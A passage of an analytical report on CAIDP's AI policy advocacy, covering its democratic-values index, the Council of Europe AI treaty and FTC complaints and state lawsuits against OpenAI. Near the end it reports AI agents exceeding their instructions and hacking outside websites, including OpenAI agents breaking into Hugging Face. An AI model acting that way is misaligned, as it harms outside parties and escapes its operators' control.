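The Index grew out of *Privacy and Human Rights*, a survey of privacy laws around the world that EPIC published with the British group Privacy International. That survey mostly described each country's laws, while CAIDP also scores governments. The first Index, in 2021, covered 30 countries. The sixth, which CAIDP launched in April 2026, covers 90 in 1,739 pages, with 8,546 footnotes and 1,483 contributors, according to Rotenberg's slides for a talk in Toronto, *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026).

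CAIDP's researchers work from laws, official documents and government actions. They score each country on 12 metrics and sort the countries into five tiers. Four metrics concern endorsement: of the OECD's AI principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and guidance on AI from privacy regulators. Three more ask whether a country has put the OECD principles, the Universal Declaration and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics into practice. The others cover public participation, access to policy documents, an independent AI agency and algorithmic transparency. (The slides list public participation twice, so they name only 11 different metrics.)

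Rotenberg says the method rests on objective, verifiable actions, but this is truer of some metrics than others. Anyone can check whether a government signed a declaration, but it is harder to judge whether the government lives up to it. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023) shows how researchers handled this in an earlier edition. For human rights, they followed the ratings of Freedom House, an American group that classes countries as free, partly free or not free. For the OECD principles, they gave top marks to Canada, France, Japan and Korea because those countries had been central to developing and implementing them, which comes close to rewarding governments for writing principles.

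CAIDP also uses the Index for advocacy. It campaigns for the AI treaty, then scores governments on whether they have endorsed it. The recommendations in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) include a right to contest adverse automated decisions and a "Termination Obligation", which comes directly from the 2018 Guidelines.

CAIDP also cites its principles to legislators. Rotenberg often testified for EPIC, and in December 2003 he appeared before the 9/11 Commission at a hearing on security and liberty. Merve Hickok, not Rotenberg, testified for CAIDP at a House hearing on advances in AI on March 8, 2023. She told the committee that the United States lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise to manage the consequences of rapid change. CAIDP also sends committees written statements on subjects from health care to the power consumption of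 data centers. It lists dozens of these submissions to governments and international bodies, but the list doesn't show whether they influenced policy.

### The AI treaty

A government can endorse all these principles without changing anything. In 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries, warned that "soft-law instruments and self-regulation have proven so far not sufficient" to protect rights from AI. The warning applies equally to the Guidelines and the Index. Rotenberg has responded by campaigning for binding law, above all the treaty that the Council of Europe later drafted.

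The campaign had mixed results. In January 2023 the committee drafting the treaty excluded civil society groups from its drafting group, and CAIDP protested that it had contributed to the Council's work for more than two years. Civil society groups then opposed proposed exemptions for national security and private companies. Under the final terms, which CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes, countries must assess the risks of AI systems, provide remedies for victims of human rights violations and set up independent oversight. They need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defense. It does cover companies, but each country may either apply the treaty's rules to them directly or take "other measures".

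In his Toronto slides, Rotenberg wrote that NGOs had succeeded in keeping private companies within the treaty's scope. That is correct, but it leaves out the choice that governments kept for themselves.

Nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, signed the treaty on the first day, September 5, 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The European Union signed on behalf of its 27 members. In May 2026 Rotenberg put the number of signatories at 45, while the Council of Europe counts 21, probably because he counted the EU's members separately. Ratifications matter more than signatures because the treaty needs five to enter into force. The Council of Europe counts only one, by the EU in May 2026.

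Rotenberg blames the Trump administration for abandoning the treaty and leaving "a dangerous vacuum" in global AI governance. He objects to governments that invoke sovereignty to shield surveillance and repression from outside scrutiny, but not to national control of AI as such. He accepts that governments may want to protect critical infrastructure, keep personal data within their borders or make sure that people can contest AI decisions in national courts.

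In *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, published by Tech Policy Press, CAIDP's editors named the pace of implementing and enforcing AI rules as the key challenge ahead. In April 2026, Rotenberg and Hickok addressed donors in the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*, under the headline "Stop Reinventing AI Policy. Start Funding What Already Works". CAIDP depends on foundation grants, so it has a stake in how donors respond.

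### State laws and the cost of regulation

With little prospect of a federal AI law, CAIDP has defended the states' power to write their own. In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On May 13 CAIDP wrote to the National Association of Attorneys General to oppose federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop the moratorium. The program for the launch of the latest Index, in CAIDP's *Ai and Democratic Values Roundtable* (2026), included a panel on innovative state laws and a speech by Senator Ed Markey, who had sponsored a States' Right to Regulate AI Act.

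The 2026 Index puts the United States in the third of its five tiers, which Rotenberg presents as a significant downgrade. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, reported that the country might owe its middle ranking to state laws.

In *The Case for Private AI Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that AI crosses borders so easily that state lawmakers are tempted to regulate conduct outside their states. He objected that "constitutional structure does not bend to expediency", even if lawmakers call this national leadership. He prefers private governance and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed, and expects them to serve democracy and innovation better.

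In 2026, Rotenberg addressed private governance in a four-page article, *Regulatory Inversion: When Private AI Governance Exceeds State Constraints*, in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation* (*AIRe*). The publisher, Lexxion, lists him on the journal's editorial board.

In the Toronto slides, Rotenberg answers the charge that rules slow useful technology by saying that "robust governance and innovation can coexist", and he cites the countries in the Index's top tier as evidence. That may well be true, but the Index cannot establish it. CAIDP expressly left patents, investment and effects on employment out of the 2023 edition, which it considered measures of the AI economy. Canada is also an awkward example of robust governance, since it is in the top tier although its main AI bill failed in Parliament.

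## Using consumer protection law against AI companies

With no federal AI statute to enforce, Rotenberg turned to Section 5's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which he had begun using against automated decisions while at EPIC. In a collection of material on its case against OpenAI, CAIDP (2023) lists two complaints from that period, one about tennis ratings and the other about job interviews.

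### Secret scores

On May 17, 2017, EPIC complained to the FTC about Universal Tennis, a company that rates players with a proprietary formula. Many of the players were children, and their ratings could affect their chances of a college scholarship. EPIC argued that scoring children by a secret formula is unfair because neither they nor their parents can check whether a score is right. It asked the FTC to investigate and to order the company to stop.

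EPIC filed the second complaint on November 6, 2019, against HireVue, which sold employers software that assessed job applicants from recorded video interviews, partly by analyzing their faces and voices. EPIC again argued that secret and unproven scoring was unfair, and added that HireVue had not shown that it met the OECD's new AI principles. It also made a more conventional charge of deception, alleging that HireVue used facial recognition while denying it. EPIC again asked for an investigation and an injunction.

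The FTC announced no case against either company. In January 2021 HireVue said it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces because the analysis added little to its assessments. By then many people had criticized the practice, so EPIC's complaint was at most one of several reasons for the change.

### The complaint against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model behind the paid version of its chatbot ChatGPT, on March 14, 2023. Six days later, Rotenberg and Merve Hickok announced in an open letter that they would ask the FTC for a moratorium on new commercial versions. They expected other groups to join them, but CAIDP filed the complaint alone on March 30. *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) charged that GPT-4 was "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety".

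Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own system card, a document on GPT-4's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. In it, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 could reinforce demeaning stereotypes, tended to make up facts, might help identify private individuals when combined with outside data, and could make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper. OpenAI had also recruited forecasters to study whether the release would speed up a race among AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk. CAIDP concluded that OpenAI had released the product "with full knowledge of these risks".

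Quoting OpenAI's own reports was an efficient way to show that the company knew about the risks, since it could hardly dispute its own findings. But knowing about a risk is not the same as breaking the law, and a company that expects its risk reports to be used against it as evidence has a reason to publish less. The law firm O'Melveny, in *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023), found it noteworthy that CAIDP faulted OpenAI's transparency while quoting at length from two OpenAI reports. But those reports left out what CAIDP most wanted to know, including the model's size and its training data.

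Some of CAIDP's other evidence was weaker. To show a danger to children, it described what Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, had told researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl. Its evidence on extremism came from a 2020 study of GPT-3, an older model. A stronger example was a recent fault in ChatGPT that had shown some users' chat histories to others.

CAIDP relied heavily on the FTC's advice to businesses for its legal standard. In 2020 the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau wrote that AI tools should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound", and CAIDP asserted that GPT-4 met none of these requirements. The FTC had also told companies to test their algorithms for discrimination, to consider independent audits and to do more than warn customers about misuse. This advice showed how the agency interpreted the law at the time, but it was not a set of rules, and ignoring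 it does not by itself violate Section 5.

CAIDP also described the OECD's AI principles and the Universal Guidelines as "established public policies", which the FTC may consider when it decides whether a practice is unfair. The United States had endorsed the OECD principles, but the Universal Guidelines were a civil society text that Rotenberg had helped to write. The statute, which CAIDP quoted in a footnote, does not allow such policies to be the primary basis for a finding of unfairness. The FTC would also have had to show injury to consumers under the unfairness test, which CAIDP stated twice but never applied in detail.

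The complaint looks much like the one that Rotenberg filed over Google Buzz in 2010, but it differs at almost every step:

| Step | Google Buzz (2010) | OpenAI (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Google used existing customers' data for a new service. | OpenAI released a new product. |
| Main evidence | What users saw on each screen, and harm that particular people feared | OpenAI's risk reports, expert opinion and press coverage |
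| Main charge | Google broke a promise about e-mail contacts. | OpenAI sold a product that it knew was risky. |
| Standard | Google's own privacy notice | FTC advice and statements of AI principles |
| Remedy | Make Buzz opt-in and stop using private address books. | Halt further commercial deployment and require independent assessments. |

The most important change was in the main charge. In the Buzz case, the FTC could compare Google's promise with its conduct, but OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers. CAIDP tried to get around this warning by calling the model's fabrications "deception", a word that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had used for false beliefs caused by a language model. But Section 5 is about whether the company misled its customers, and a clear warning makes that harder to prove. CAIDP replied that no company in another industry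 could sell a product with so many known dangers and escape responsibility with a disclaimer.

CAIDP did have the beginnings of a more traditional claim. It quoted computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who suspected that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on material from its training data. If so, the exam results OpenAI published to show the model's abilities may have been misleading. The FTC could have investigated those results as it would any other claim about a product's performance, but CAIDP gave the issue only one paragraph.

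The complaint was also part of a broader effort to slow AI development. The day before CAIDP filed it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, which Rotenberg signed, asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the complaint, CAIDP called the letter's request "precisely the focus" of its own. That isn't quite right, because the letter was about training more powerful systems and CAIDP wanted to restrict the sale of existing ones. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) points out that CAIDP had announced its plan before the letter appeared.

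Rotenberg's concerns went beyond consumer protection. He and Hickok wrote in their own letter of March 20 that people needed to assert control over AI "before we lose control", and they warned of catastrophic outcomes. CAIDP conceded in the complaint that existential risk was outside the FTC's legal authority, but still discussed it and quoted warnings from Stuart Russell, who now sits on CAIDP's board.

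### Could the FTC have halted GPT-4?

CAIDP pointed to two settlements in which the FTC had imposed unusually strong remedies. In May 2021 the agency finalized a settlement with Everalbum, a photo app developer it had accused of deceiving users about facial recognition and keeping the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those files, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' images. In March 2022 the FTC announced a settlement with the company formerly called Weight Watchers, which had improperly collected children's data. The company had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

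The remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement takes away what a company has built with data it should not have had. It became more attractive to the FTC after a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited the agency's power to recover money. Freeman and Bowling (2026) write in *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* that losing an algorithm may cost a company more in the long term than paying money would.

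A halt to GPT-4 would have been a much larger step. In both settlements, the FTC had first investigated, identified particular data that the company had allegedly obtained or kept improperly, and secured the company's agreement. CAIDP wanted to stop further deployment of an entire family of models. In its complaint, it asked the FTC to find that OpenAI had broken the law and to order a halt, without specifying which should come first. Its March 20 letter urging the FTC to "hit the pause button" suggests that it wanted the halt quickly.

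O'Melveny doubted that the FTC could impose an early pause. The agency can ask a federal court for an injunction, or hold its own proceeding and issue a cease-and-desist order, which the company can appeal. To start either process, it needs reason to believe that a company is violating the law, and it would probably have to investigate first. The rules for generative AI that CAIDP also requested would have taken even longer, because the FTC must show that a practice is widespread, invite comments and offer a hearing. The firm also worried that slowing American companies could help Chinese ones.

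Other countries' laws allowed regulators to act quickly. The day after CAIDP filed its complaint, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop collecting Italian users' data, saying that the company had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not verify users' ages. The Italian authority was enforcing a comprehensive privacy law, and the FTC had no equivalent law to enforce.

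Others opposed a pause no matter who ordered it. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Meyer described as favorable to big technology companies, wrote that "the sky is not falling, and Skynet is not on the horizon", referring to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He was responding to the Future of Life Institute's letter, but his objection also applies to CAIDP's position.

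CAIDP answered that OpenAI had skipped a basic safeguard, an independent assessment before release, and that institutions and laws needed time to catch up. It said it favored growth and innovation. It also quoted a comparison with new medicines, which companies must test on small groups before regulators allow wider use. That is a reasonable argument for a licensing system, but Congress has created one for medicines and not for AI, so CAIDP had a better case for an investigation than for a halt.

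### The FTC's investigations

At first CAIDP did not receive even an acknowledgement from the FTC, and its representative asked the agency whether it had opened an investigation. On July 10, 2023, CAIDP filed a supplement with new evidence. Three days later, newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and had sent the company a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that the agency uses to gather evidence before any lawsuit.

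CAIDP said that the FTC had opened "the investigation CAIDP requested" and that the agency's questions closely followed the issues in its complaint and supplement. The questions did overlap with those issues, covering privacy, bias, the leaked chat histories and complaints of harms that OpenAI had listed as "safety challenges" in its system card. But the system card was public and OpenAI had reported the leak itself, so the FTC did not need CAIDP to find either. The supplement probably came too late to shape such a detailed list of questions. The March complaint could have influenced it, but the overlap doesn't prove this.

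Another law firm, FKKS, which has a large advertising practice, was struck by the same document's "clear focus on the advertising and marketing claims". The FTC had asked for all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about its products' capabilities and accuracy, its disclosures about their limits, and any research on how well consumers understood them. It also asked what OpenAI did to prevent false or disparaging statements about real people, a subject that CAIDP had hardly raised in March. The firm's specialty may explain its emphasis, but the questions suggest that the FTC was looking for the kind of false statement that CAIDP's complaint mostly did not identify.

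In mid-November CAIDP filed a second supplement, 37 pages long, along with a letter to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan. The supplement described action by foreign regulators, new problems with ChatGPT and what CAIDP considered OpenAI's failure to keep its commitments. CAIDP asked the FTC to move forward and order safeguards. The agency announced no such order, and CAIDP could do little but keep asking, because the courts will not force the FTC to enforce Section 5.

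President Trump made Andrew Ferguson chairman of the FTC in January 2025. According to Freeman and Bowling, the agency then withdrew much of the guidance it had issued under Khan and moved away from treating biased AI as an unfair practice. Ferguson said the FTC would not act as a "general AI regulator" unless Congress authorized it. Trump also removed the two Democratic commissioners, and by May 2026 only two of the five seats were filled. It was unclear whether the agency would keep making companies delete algorithms.

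These changes badly weakened complaints like CAIDP's, which relied heavily on guidance and broad claims about bias. They did less damage to ordinary deception cases. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when independent tests found it was about 53 percent accurate. The FTC also obtained an $18 million judgment against Air AI over claims that its software could replace human representatives and bring business owners large profits. In September 2025 the agency began a study of companion chatbots, covering OpenAI and six other companies, but the study had not led to any enforcement by May 2026.

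The FTC then investigated OpenAI again for a different reason. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that in the preceding months, AI companies had disclosed that their agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. The FTC's announcement came a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026).

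The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A source told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that each was more than 50 pages long and that the agency planned to compel senior executives to testify. The FTC wanted marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. This suggests that it may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what happened, which would turn a dispute about dangerous AI into a traditional question of deception.

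CAIDP warned in 2023 about losing control of AI, but there is no evidence that its complaint led to the 2026 investigation. By early December 2026, the FTC had not announced a lawsuit or consent order against OpenAI.

### Other complaints and the state lawsuits

CAIDP's next complaint, in August 2023, was more like the Buzz complaint. Zoom had changed its terms of service in a way that seemed to allow it to train AI on customers' calls and messages. After a public outcry, it said it would not do so without their consent. CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate under Section 5. Zoom was still bound by its earlier consent order, so a proven breach could have led to civil penalties. The FTC did not announce a case, but in February 2024 it warned businesses that quietly and retroactively changing their terms to cover new AI tools could be deceptive. Other companies were also changing their terms by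 then, so the warning is weak evidence of CAIDP's influence.

EPIC filed its own complaint against OpenAI on October 29, 2024, four and a half years after Rotenberg left. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) is better argued than CAIDP's and goes through the unfairness test part by part. For example, EPIC argued that people could not reasonably avoid harm because they had no practical way to learn that OpenAI had collected their data, and no way to remove it from a trained model.

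EPIC's deception charge was also more concrete. OpenAI had told the public that its models did not store copies of the information they learned from, but researchers had prompted ChatGPT to reproduce large amounts of its training data, including personal information. EPIC's third theory was that OpenAI had given other companies the means to commit unfair and deceptive practices by selling them access to faulty models. Besides audits and testing, EPIC asked the FTC to make OpenAI delete models built on illegally obtained data. This remedy is closer to the earlier settlements than a general halt is.

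The two groups also disagreed about which dangers mattered. EPIC said OpenAI's work on "far-flung existential risks" did not protect consumers from the errors and bias they already faced, while Rotenberg had signed a letter about such risks. But EPIC's complaint shared a weakness with CAIDP's, because it relied partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as established public policy. Trump revoked that order less than three months after EPIC filed.

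State attorneys general have a major advantage over both groups because they can enforce their states' laws in court without waiting for the FTC. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deceptive practices under state law for marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous information. Separate counts of unfair and unconscionable practices cover, among other things, weak age checks and the collection of children's data without parental consent. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

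The deception count has the same basic structure as the Buzz case, but the suit does not depend on that count. Florida also alleged negligence and defective design and asked the court to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) welcomed the case as proof that existing laws apply to AI. There is no evidence that CAIDP influenced Florida's decision to sue.

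A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, the same day the FTC sent its subpoenas. According to Curi, they relied on consumer protection laws and alleged that OpenAI had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety, so this case also rests on a claim of deception.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026) article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation is about how OpenAI built and tested its systems, so California could make it even if OpenAI had never promised that they were safe.
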